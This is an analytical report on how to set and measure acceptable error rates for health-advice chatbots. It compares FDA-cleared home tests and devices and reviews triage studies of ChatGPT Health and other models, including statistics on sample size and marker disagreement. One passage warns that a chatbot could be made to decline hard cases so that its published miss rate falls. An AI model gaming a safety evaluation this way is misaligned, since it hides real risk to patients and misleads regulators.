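OraQuick and glucose meters are closer to chatbots in that the user acts on the result without a professional in between. In 2012 the FDA authorised OraQuick as the first rapid HIV test for people to take and read at home. According to *In-Home HIV Test Empowers Patients*, untrained users found 88 of 96 infections and got one false positive among 4,903 uninfected people. *First rapid over-the-counter home HIV test given OK* gives a slightly higher sensitivity of 92.98% (95% confidence interval 86.64% to 96.92%) and adds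 that this was lower than in professional use.

The FDA's *Facts About In-Home HIV Testing* tells users to expect about one false negative in every 12 tests of infected people. A person who wrongly believes they don't have HIV may pass it on. The FDA's advisers still voted 17 to 0 that the test's benefits outweighed its risks, according to POZ, a magazine about HIV. Their main worry had been the test's lower sensitivity, but the FDA expected a net benefit to public health.

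A rough calculation shows that a home HIV test can miss some infections and still increase the number found. Infection Control Today's *FDA Approves First OTC Home-Use HIV Test Kit* gives official estimates that 1.2 million Americans had HIV and that about one in five of them, or 240,000 people, did not know it. If a tenth of these had used the home test once, it would have found about 22,000 infections and missed about 2,000. That would have been about 2,000 fewer than if all 24,000 had taken a perfect test at a clinic, but 22,000 more than if none of them had been tested. Counting only infections found, the home test does better unless more than about 92% of its users would otherwise have gone to a clinic. *First Home-Use HIV Kit Approved for Self-Testing* describes the test as an option for people who might be unlikely to go to a clinic, so the true share was probably much lower.

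This calculation leaves out what people do after a negative result. In the trial, about 1 person in 52 was infected, compared with about 1 in 614 of those who tested negative. A negative result is therefore reassuring, but not about recent infections, because the test is unreliable for the first three months. The FDA warns people not to rely on a negative result when deciding whether to take risks. Some people will buy the test to make that decision, and if enough of them take more risks after testing negative, the 2,000 missed infections could do more harm than they would have done without the test.

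The FDA's limits for home glucose meters allow at most 17 readings to be off by more than 15%, and at most three by more than 20%, in a study of 350 people with one reading each. Participants must work from the draft instructions without training or help. The maker must also explain why each of the larger errors would not endanger users "when billions of tests are performed". This requirement matters for any widely used product, because 1% of a billion readings is ten million.

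The FDA is particularly strict about low blood sugar, which can quickly become dangerous. It considers ISO 15197, the international standard for home blood glucose meters, insufficient to protect home users, partly because of how it treats low readings. A testing protocol by Klonoff, Parkes and Kovatchev, which has similar limits, allows an error of 15 mg/dL whenever the true value is below 100 mg/dL. A person whose blood sugar is 60 mg/dL, and who needs to eat something sugary, could then get a reassuring reading of 75. Under the FDA's 15% limit, the reading could be no higher than 69, which would still look low. A meter should display an error code instead of a number when a value is outside the range it can measure.

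Regulators also consider what is technically achievable when they set limits. The FDA expects existing technology to meet its criteria, and it may accept a meter that falls short if other features compensate. *FDA relaxes accuracy goals for POC blood glucose monitoring* (McCarty, 2016) reports that the agency proposed goals that some considered unattainable, then eased them for meters used by professionals but not for home meters. The FDA gives separate advice for the two because home users differ widely in eyesight, dexterity and training, and may store test strips badly. An accepted error rate therefore partly reflects what manufacturers could do at the time, and the limit for chatbots should tighten as models improve.

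### What makes an error rate tolerable

The FDA's clearance of Apple's feature, with a sensitivity of 41.2%, does not justify accepting System B's 80%, because the two products' misses have different consequences. The people Apple's feature misses get no alert, and they usually have years in which to find out. System B tells 200 people with an emergency that they do not need urgent care, and some of them have only hours. It may also talk them out of a visit they were about to make, whereas people who get no alert from their watch are mostly no worse off than before.

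The consequences of a false alarm matter just as much. System A's specificity of 80% is far better than DermaSensor's, but its false alarms send people straight to an emergency department, while DermaSensor's lead to a dermatologist's appointment that a physician has agreed is needed. A chatbot that merely suggested a blood pressure check when a user's history made it worthwhile would be much like Apple's feature. It could miss many cases and still be useful, as long as it never told users who got no suggestion that their blood pressure was fine.

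Five products are too few to show the highest error rate the FDA would accept. The agency accepted all five, so they also provide little evidence of what rates it would have refused. Its stated reasons are easier to apply to chatbots than its numbers. For example, a company that wants to rely on the IDx-DR decision should have to show that the condition its chatbot misses progresses slowly and that users are likely to be checked again.

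### ISO 14971 and the maker's own policy

Device makers usually justify the remaining errors using ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. DermaSensor's maker applied it. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A maker lists everything that could go wrong, estimates both quantities for each item, and compares the result with criteria it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the maker has to reduce it or show that the medical benefits outweigh it. It must then judge whether all the remaining risks together are acceptable.

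The probability of harm is the chance that the device creates a dangerous situation multiplied by the chance that the situation leads to harm. If one in five missed emergencies leads to lasting harm, then lasting harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations with System A and 1 in 2,500 with System B.

ISO 14971 leaves the maker to decide whether either figure is acceptable. The maker's management must write a policy for setting the criteria, which must take account of regulations, the current state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. Three companies could follow the standard correctly and reach different decisions. A company whose criteria allowed lasting harm in up to 1 in 5,000 conversations could release System A but not System B. One that allowed up to 1 in 1,000 could release both, and one that allowed up to 1 in 100,000 could release neither.

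ISO 14971 is still useful because it requires a company to write down its criteria before it sees the results and to apply them consistently. Outsiders can then object to a specific number instead of a general assurance of safety. For an authorised device, the FDA also judges the benefits and risks itself rather than relying only on the maker's policy. A company that sells a general-purpose model without a declared medical purpose may face no such check. It could adopt the standard voluntarily, but unless it published its criteria and let someone else verify that it met them, the policy would protect users only as far as the company chose.

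Assessing risks one at a time also makes trade-offs easy to overlook. A typical risk file lists needless hospital trips and missed heart attacks separately, so the maker still needs something like a harm ratio to weigh them against each other.

### One question or any question

Each of these products answers one question for a defined group of people. DermaSensor, for example, helps physicians decide whether a spot that already worries them needs a specialist. The FDA could ask for a trial in which that question had a correct answer for every patient, so the trial's error rate described the product. A chatbot answers whatever people ask, including questions nobody anticipated in testing. Its users are not one defined group, and many of their questions have no single correct answer, so no trial can produce an error rate that describes it as a whole.

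When a tool has a narrow purpose, users can also know what a negative result does not rule out. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, and its label includes a warning that it does not detect other diseases. Someone who asks a chatbot about blurred vision expects it to consider every likely cause, so missing glaucoma would be an error.

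The devices also change less than chatbots do. An outside company locked IDx-DR's software for the whole trial, so all the results apply to a single version. Apple may make only certain kinds of changes without a new application, and must show that each new version performs no worse than the original. Chatbot makers replace their models often, and a new model can improve on most questions while getting worse on some.

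The best reply to these objections is that a regulator can set a separate limit for each type of question. OpenAI is probably right that testing a chatbot on every disease is infeasible, but there are far fewer types of question than diseases, and the precedents suggest what kind of limit would suit each. Advice on whether a symptom needs urgent care calls for high sensitivity, because an urgent condition cannot wait and "stay at home" explicitly reassures the user. Advice on doses could have two limits, as glucose meters do, with a small allowance for minor errors and almost none for dangerous ones. For suggestions to get checked for a slow disease, the required sensitivity could be low, as it was for Apple's feature. General health information has no close precedent among these devices, but a fairly loose limit would probably be enough.

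Some conversations fall under more than one type. Someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen for stomach pain is asking about a medicine, but the pain may come from a bleeding ulcer. Such a conversation should have to meet the limits for both medicines and urgent symptoms. If the chatbot considers only the medicine and overlooks the ulcer, it has missed an emergency, even if the dose is accurate. The limit for urgent symptoms would therefore apply to every conversation that mentions one, whatever the user first asked.

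Some questions will not fit any type that a company has tested. A glucose meter displays an error code when a value is outside its range, and IDx-DR calls for new photographs or a referral when the images are too poor. A chatbot could tell the user that it cannot judge the problem safely and suggest who can. Too many such replies would make it useless to people with nobody else to ask, and declining to answer can be a severe omission. In the IDx-DR trial, about 30% of the people whose images were too poor to analyse had the disease, slightly more than among everyone else. A company should therefore report how often its chatbot declines to answer and count the emergencies among those conversations. Otherwise, it could reduce its published miss rate by having the chatbot decline the hardest cases.

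## Choosing test cases that resemble real use

A chatbot can meet a strict limit on missed emergencies if the emergencies in the test are easy to recognise. Test writers tend to choose clear-cut cases because each case needs an agreed answer before replies can be marked. When test cases are easier or harder than those in real use, or come in a different mix, the results can make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is. This distortion is called spectrum bias.

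### How the choice of patients changes measured accuracy

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease unless researchers try it on a broad enough range of sick and healthy people. One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance some cancers release. Doctors welcomed the test at first but later lost faith in it.

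*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the problem with an invented test for bacterial infection. In one study, the infected patients come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the uninfected ones from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a second study, of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's.

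UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns against sampling people with and without a disease separately, because it is often more obvious who has the disease than it would be in practice. Most sets of vignettes, the written patient cases used as test questions, have the same weakness. The writer chooses a diagnosis and adds symptoms that fit it, but the symptoms a person has at home may fit several diagnoses, none of them well.

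Spectrum bias changes sensitivity and specificity, so adjusting for prevalence does not remove it. That adjustment corrects only the predictive values, and anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate it.

Sensitivity and specificity can change with prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* concedes this, but its advice to treat them as stable for all practical purposes is too relaxed. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose. The changes can be much larger for a single test. Among studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% where a quarter of the patients had a clot to 98% where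 82% did, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

Prevalence cannot cause these changes directly, because sensitivity depends only on people with the disease and specificity only on people without it, so something else must differ between the settings. Where a disease is common, as in a specialist clinic, it is often more advanced and easier to detect. Family doctors also refer patients who look as if they have the disease, so even those without it are hard to tell apart from those with it, which lowers specificity. The people who interpret the results may also call more borderline results positive when they expect many of the patients to be ill.

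Each of these mechanisms could affect a test of a chatbot. People may ask about a symptom hours before it becomes obvious, and no doctor has screened them first. Clinicians grading a test set full of emergencies may also be more likely to call a borderline case urgent than on an ordinary shift.

Suppose that System A catches every textbook emergency but only 80% of emergencies with vaguer symptoms. If three-quarters of the emergencies in a test are textbook cases, its measured sensitivity is 95%. If only a quarter of emergencies in real use are textbook cases, its sensitivity falls to 85%, and it misses 150 of the 1,000 emergencies instead of 50. With a harm ratio of 100, its loss rises from 24,800 to 34,800. System A would therefore beat a comparator with a loss of 30,000 in the test but do worse than it in real use.

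### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

The best-known test of a health chatbot shows how much a result can depend on a few cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January, within days of its launch, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs.

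They then presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, which had a single correct answer.

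| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergency vignettes (51.6%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The four emergency vignettes covered only two diagnoses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The average of 51.6% is therefore far from the miss rate for either condition, which was 87.5% for asthma and 15.6% for ketoacidosis.

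Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health directed the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The same product would have had a miss rate of 17.2% (33 of 192) if these cases had been part of the main set, and zero if the set had contained only the textbook emergencies.

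ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with a well-known pattern but did worse when urgency depended on how a condition was developing. In the asthma case with test results, its answer included the slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but its reasoning was that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

Extra information did not always help. All five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with laboratory results, which were only mildly abnormal, and some of the replies called them reassuring. But among patients who could safely stay at home, adding findings cut over-triage from 95.3% to 34.4%. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no laboratory results, so their over-triage rate is probably closer to 95.3% than to the overall 64.8% (83 of 128).

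That over-triage was fairly mild. Most of these replies recommended a scheduled appointment, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. Many of them would not count as errors in a two-level test like the one for Systems A and B, so comparing the 64.8% with System A's 20% rate of needless referrals would make ChatGPT Health look worse than it should.

In borderline cases, the share of responses in which the advice changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the patient passed on someone else's opinion. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the changed advice was still within the range that the physicians accepted.

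The researchers also recorded when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a suicide and crisis line. In one scenario, a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which are irrelevant to the risk. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

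This may be the most worrying result in the study, and it does not depend on where doctors draw the line between urgent and emergency care. A safety banner that normal blood test results can switch off is faulty by any reasonable standard. The 27-year-old patient still received guidance without the banner, because the written advice was always to see somebody within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

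### The same emergencies in other answer formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to answer in an unusual format. It had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, state its confidence and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this format affected the results in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient is a white man who faces no barriers to care and doesn't pass on anyone else's opinion.

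One format kept the original prompt. A second presented each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and let the model answer freely. A third used the same patient message but asked for a single-letter answer. Each model answered twice, and two AI judges converted the free answers into letters. The table shows how many of 12 answers to each emergency vignette recommended going to the emergency department immediately.

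| Emergency vignette | Original prompt | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6, depending on the judge | 12 |
| Asthma, with results | 12 | 7 or 8, depending on the judge | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Under-triage was 35% in a fourth format, which kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer. Accuracy over all 60 vignettes ranged only from 78.7% to 84.4% across the four formats, so anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would not have seen that changing the format tripled the measured miss rate for emergencies.

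The judges classed every answer in the 50% as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The four-level scale has no level for "today", which falls between now and 24 to 48 hours, and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. They therefore rounded the advice down to the less urgent level, and a careful answer was counted as a missed emergency.

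Whether this advice should count as an error depends on what the patient does next. A patient who has no meter and follows the instructions will go to hospital at once, which is correct, but one who reads only "be seen today" may book an evening appointment. Both outcomes differ from waiting two days, so a scale for testing chatbots should include a same-day level and record separately whether the chatbot gives the right conditions for going to hospital.

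Requiring models to answer with a letter can also cause errors that they would avoid in free text. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of 25 letter answers. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 25 free-text answers and 4 letter answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The letter format made models look worse on this asthma case but better on the original vignettes, so no simple correction for format is possible.

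The correct answer for the asthma case is also disputed. The patient has used a rescue inhaler four times without relief but can still speak in full sentences. A physician on the replication team, with experience in emergency departments and telephone triage, disagreed that this patient must go to the emergency department immediately. The three physicians who chose the original label relied on published guidelines and thought that no experienced clinician would delay. One doctor's disagreement does not prove them wrong, but it makes the asthma case a poor basis for 85% of a headline figure.

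The replication also has weaknesses. The models gave a new answer in each format, so a difference between formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. The two AI judges disagreed on 11.5% of free answers to the rewritten cases, and a single physician checked the rewrites and a sample of the judges' decisions. The 17% (eight errors in 48) should be compared with ChatGPT Health's one error in four, or 25%, on the basic version of the emergency vignettes, rather than with the 51.6%, which covers all 16 conditions. That comparison is very weak evidence about which system is safer.

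Testing only the basic version probably also made the six models look better than they are. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus all 16 variants of each case without test results, it recommended emergency care in 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. It did worse when the patient repeated someone else's opinion. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of both cases.

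### What remains of the original warning

The 51.6% rate of missed emergencies for ChatGPT Health comes from two diagnoses, one with a disputed label, and from a test format in which the product could not ask questions or recommend same-day care. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary use.

The ketoacidosis errors are harder to dismiss because nobody disputes that this condition is an emergency. For the patient with laboratory results, the six other models recommended hospital every time, in every format. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong answer to five of the 16 versions of that case, although the clinical facts were identical. The differences may come from chance or from details that should not matter, but in either case a patient who asks once could get the wrong answer.

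The finding that the crisis banner is unreliable also still stands, since the replication did not test it. The broader argument, that a company should show how its product handles emergencies before millions of people rely on it, stands too. The size of the problem in the current product is unknown, because ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5 in January and OpenAI has revised it since.

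### Reweighting to a realistic mix

Even a well-marked test can give a misleading overall error rate if emergencies make up a far larger share of its questions than they do in ordinary use. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease to three chatbots in July. Fifty questions were low-risk, 50 were moderate-risk and 50 were high-risk, meaning they called for immediate emergency care. Physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. Their five-level scale included same-day care, which the scale in the ChatGPT Health study did not.

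ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 of the 150 questions, or 4.7%. Four of the errors were among the 50 high-risk questions (8%) and three among the other 100 (3%). Xiao and colleagues say plainly that their set does not represent what patients ask in practice. Reweighting corrects for this by giving each group its share of real conversations:

overall under-triage rate = high-risk share × high-risk rate + other share × other rate

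If 1% of real conversations are high-risk, the result for ChatGPT-5.5 is 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 3%, or 3.05%.

| Model | Whole test | High-risk questions | Other questions | Reweighted to 1% high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 3% | 3.05% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6% | 6.10% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 9% | 9.13% |

Reweighting makes every model look about a third better, but it doesn't change the danger to someone with a high-risk problem. Among 1,000 such people, ChatGPT-5.5 would still under-triage 80. Even if it under-triaged all 1,000, its reweighted rate would be 3.97%, lower than the 4.7% it scored in the original test.

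The reweighted rate is still useful for estimating how many people receive advice that is not urgent enough. It has to appear next to the rate for high-risk cases, and a limit on missed emergencies should apply to the high-risk rate. With only 50 high-risk questions, the 8% is a rough estimate.

Severity also matters within that 8%. By the study's definitions, one of ChatGPT-5.5's four high-risk errors was severe. In the other three, it recommended same-day care instead of immediate care, but even a few hours can be too long for someone with a blood clot in the lung.

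Reweighting also assumes that each group of test questions resembles the same group in real use. The 3% for other questions comes from an equal mix of low and moderate risk. If all three errors were in moderate-risk questions, the error rate for those was 6%, and a population with many more low-risk questions would have a lower overall rate than 3.05%. More seriously, reweighting cannot account for questions that the test leaves out. Xiao and colleagues removed 12 candidate questions because they contained too little information and 10 because the experts could not settle on a stable answer. This made the marking more reliable, but real users send such questions too.

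A balanced test of specific diagnoses has the same problem. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 160 real patients with low back pain, 20 for each of eight diagnoses. When given detailed information, ChatGPT 5.1 was right in 93.1% of cases about whether the problem was musculoskeletal and, if it was not, where to refer the patient. But it recognised only 60% of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that can damage the spine.

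The patients came from an orthopaedic clinic, and the researchers included only those who later received a definitive diagnosis. Many people with back pain never get one, and a chatbot has to advise them too, so using real records doesn't guarantee a realistic test.

### Building a better set of cases

A better set would start with what people report. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, using a year of contacts with Germany's medical on-call service, which people reach by telephone, online or in person. They drew 50,000 triage questionnaires at random from 3.2 million, and software grouped those with similar answers. They produced one representative case for each large enough group, and an AI model turned each case into a short written description.

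The result was 514 vignettes covering 96.8% of the sample. Each one has a weight, equal to the number of real contacts in its group. This makes it possible to estimate a miss rate for the population instead of the test set:

weighted miss rate = total weight of missed emergency vignettes / total weight of all emergency vignettes

Suppose three emergency vignettes represent 200, 50 and 10 contacts, and a chatbot misses only the last. Its unweighted miss rate is 33%, and its weighted miss rate is 3.8% (10 of 260). The unweighted rate exaggerates how many people are affected, while the weighted rate makes it easy to overlook a complete failure on one kind of emergency. A report should give the weighted rate and list every type of emergency the chatbot missed.

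The German vignettes are not ready to serve as an official test. Each represents the typical member of its group, so the set tends to leave out unusual versions of a disease, which chatbots often get wrong. Women make up 70.9% of the weighted cases but 57.4% of the sample, and almost no children aged 9 to 13 remain. The triage software's recommendations are also not confirmed diagnoses. In a preliminary review, medical experts found some contradictory timelines and missing details. Seidel and colleagues plan to have physicians revise every case and five experts agree on its urgency before releasing the set.

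People who contact an on-call service also differ from people who open a chatbot. In the German data, 7.1% of contacts were emergencies, compared with the 1% assumed for Systems A and B, and few people call such a service to ask about vitamins. The best source of test cases for a chatbot would be a random sample of its own health conversations, taken with users' consent and stripped of identifying details. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have shown that this is feasible by collecting volunteers' complete ChatGPT histories. Such a sample would show how people phrase their questions and what they leave out. But nobody knows how most of these people's illnesses turned out, so clinicians would have to judge the correct advice from the conversation, or researchers would have to follow up with some users.

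A random sample also contains few emergencies. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 conversations would include about ten, and perhaps none of the rarer kinds. Testers therefore need to add emergencies and report them separately from the random sample. Seidel and colleagues partly did this by keeping 16 small groups made up entirely of emergencies, but these accounted for only 257 of the 50,000 contacts.

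The added cases should include early and ambiguous versions of each emergency as well as textbook ones, because the textbook cases in the ChatGPT Health study revealed no errors. Testers should withhold only information that the patient would plausibly lack. In that study, the ketoacidosis case without test results concerned a man who already knew he had type 1 diabetes, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that he would normally be able to measure his own glucose. A more realistic case without a reading would be someone with undiagnosed diabetes.

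Results broken down by age, sex, language or other characteristics are informative only if each group has enough cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients. The data were compatible with a true difference from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 against them. This result doesn't establish whether the product treats the groups equally, and it should not be reported as evidence that it does. Changing only the patient's sex or race in an otherwise identical case is an efficient way to look for unequal treatment, but it cannot show whether people in different groups describe the same illness differently.

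Some cases should stay secret. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their vignettes, which made the replication possible, but a later model may have been trained on them. A regulator could publish part of a test set so that others can criticise it, and keep the rest for the official test.

The test should also let the chatbot ask questions. In the replication, 60% of free answers made the advice depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. If the conversation stops there, the test scores unfinished advice. The missing answers may matter a lot. In the back pain study, ChatGPT 5.1 identified the correct musculoskeletal diagnosis in 35.0% of cases from the patient's main complaint alone, and in 87.5% once it had a structured questionnaire. Some of the information in the questionnaire came from a physical examination, so a chatbot could not obtain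 all of it by asking.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model that asks for a fact gets the same answer. For the ketoacidosis case, the patient could report a high glucose reading in one script and have no meter in another. If the chatbot asks something the script doesn't cover, the patient says they don't know. A chatbot that doesn't ask about glucose isn't given the reading, and any harm from that omission shows up in its final advice.

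Graders should score the first reply as well as the last, because some people will stop reading after the first. Scripts are also realistic only if patients understand each question and answer it accurately, which has to be tested with real users.

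## How many cases are needed and who marks the answers

Even a realistic set of cases can be too small to show that a chatbot's error rate is within a limit. Markers also make mistakes, which can distort the measured error rate no matter how many cases the test includes.

### What a test without errors proves

A chatbot that makes a severe error in one conversation in 50 has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 conversations without one. In general, if the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

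upper 95% limit = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular serious complication, provided they have done more than 30 operations. The true error rate could still be above the limit, but the chance of an error-free test would then be less than 5%.

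Testers can show that a chatbot misses fewer than about 10% of emergencies if it misses none in 30 test cases. They need far more cases for rare errors. To show that a chatbot recommends a lethal dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations about medicines, they need about 30,000 such conversations without that error. If they find one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of conversations, so they need about 47,000.

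*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three is a poor way to compare products because it gives a pessimistic limit instead of a best estimate. If one chatbot makes no errors in 300 cases and another makes none in 3,000, their upper limits are 1% and 0.1%. That difference comes from the number of cases tested and doesn't show that the second chatbot is ten times safer.

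### The range around a measured miss rate

In the respiratory test, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk questions, or 8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 2% to 19%. It includes System A's miss rate of 5% and almost reaches System B's 20%. A regulator with a 10% ceiling could not tell from this result whether the model's true rate was safely below the ceiling or far above it.

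The interval narrows slowly as the test grows. The table shows what a measured miss rate of 5% implies.

| Missed emergencies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 of 200 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

A company whose model misses 5% of emergencies would need to test it on roughly 200 emergency cases to show that it meets a 10% ceiling. It would need more to be confident of passing, since the measured rate could exceed 5% by chance. If the ceiling also applied to people writing in a second language, the company would need a separate set of about 200 emergency cases written by them.

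### Many versions of the same case

All these calculations assume independent cases. The 51.6% miss rate for ChatGPT Health came from 64 responses, but these were 16 variants of each of four vignettes. A model that misjudges an asthma attack in one variant will probably misjudge it in the next, so the second response adds little information. The design effect measures how much a test loses in this way:

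design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per vignette, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses to the same vignette, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With 16 variants and an assumed ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13. The 64 responses therefore provide about as much evidence as 64 / 13, or roughly five, independent cases. A standard approximation puts the true miss rate between 40% and 63% if all 64 responses are independent, and between 18% and 84% if they are equivalent to only five.

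The study's own counts suggest a ρ nearer 0.6, though four vignettes are too few to estimate it well. Even at 0.6, the 64 responses would be equivalent to only about six independent cases. Adding variants would hardly help, because at a ρ of 0.8 one vignette can't count for more than 1.25 cases, however many variants it has. Presenting 64 different emergencies once each would have required the same number of responses and given a far better estimate of the miss rate.

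Clustering also makes good results less certain. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies. If the responses were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 2.3% for its miss rate in such cases. But they came from variants of only eight vignettes, and if the variants added no information, the upper limit would be 31%.

### Showing that a model is no worse than a nurse

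A small test can detect only large differences, so finding no difference between a model and a nurse does not show that they are equally safe. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* tested five chatbots on 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis. It detected no overall difference in safety but warns that this does not establish equivalent safety. With 61 independent cases per chatbot and error rates of about 5%, a test could easily miss a difference of eight percentage points in either direction.

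A non-inferiority test deals with this by setting a margin, the largest amount by which the model may be worse than the comparator. The model passes only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse than the margin. The number of emergencies needed is approximately

emergencies per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected miss rates of the model and the comparator. The 1.96 is for a one-sided 2.5% test, in which a model that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which means that a model exactly as good as the comparator has an 80% chance of passing. If both miss 5% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, the test needs about 1,860 emergencies per group.

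If 1% of conversations are emergencies, a random sample would need 186,000 conversations to include 1,860 emergencies. Giving the same cases to the model and the nurses reduces the number of emergencies needed. If each also misses half of the emergencies that the other misses, about 980 are enough to test both.

The margin should depend on what patients stand to lose, even if a company is short of cases and a margin of five points would need only about 300 emergencies per group. In the running example, a margin of two points allows up to 20 more missed emergencies per 100,000 conversations. At H = 100, these are as bad as 2,000 needless visits, so the model should save at least that many visits or offer something of similar value, such as advice where no nurse line exists.

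The margin also has to be small compared with the comparator's improvement over people's own judgement. In the earlier example, people left to their own judgement missed 30% of emergencies. A nurse who misses 5% improves on that by 25 percentage points, and a two-point margin gives up at most 8% of that improvement. With a 25-point margin, a model no better than people's own judgement could pass.

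Margins can also add up. If a company compares each new model only with the previous one, and each misses two percentage points more emergencies, the fifth replacement will miss 10 percentage points more than the original. Comparing every version with the same nurses prevents this.

### How often clinicians agree

A large test gives a reliable miss rate only if the markers can recognise a wrong answer, and doctors often disagree about which answers are wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

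Differences between individual physicians, including how strictly they marked, explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and most of the rest was specific to the case. Physicians largely agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation had missing context or ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can reduce disagreement somewhat by scripting the patient's answers to likely questions, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

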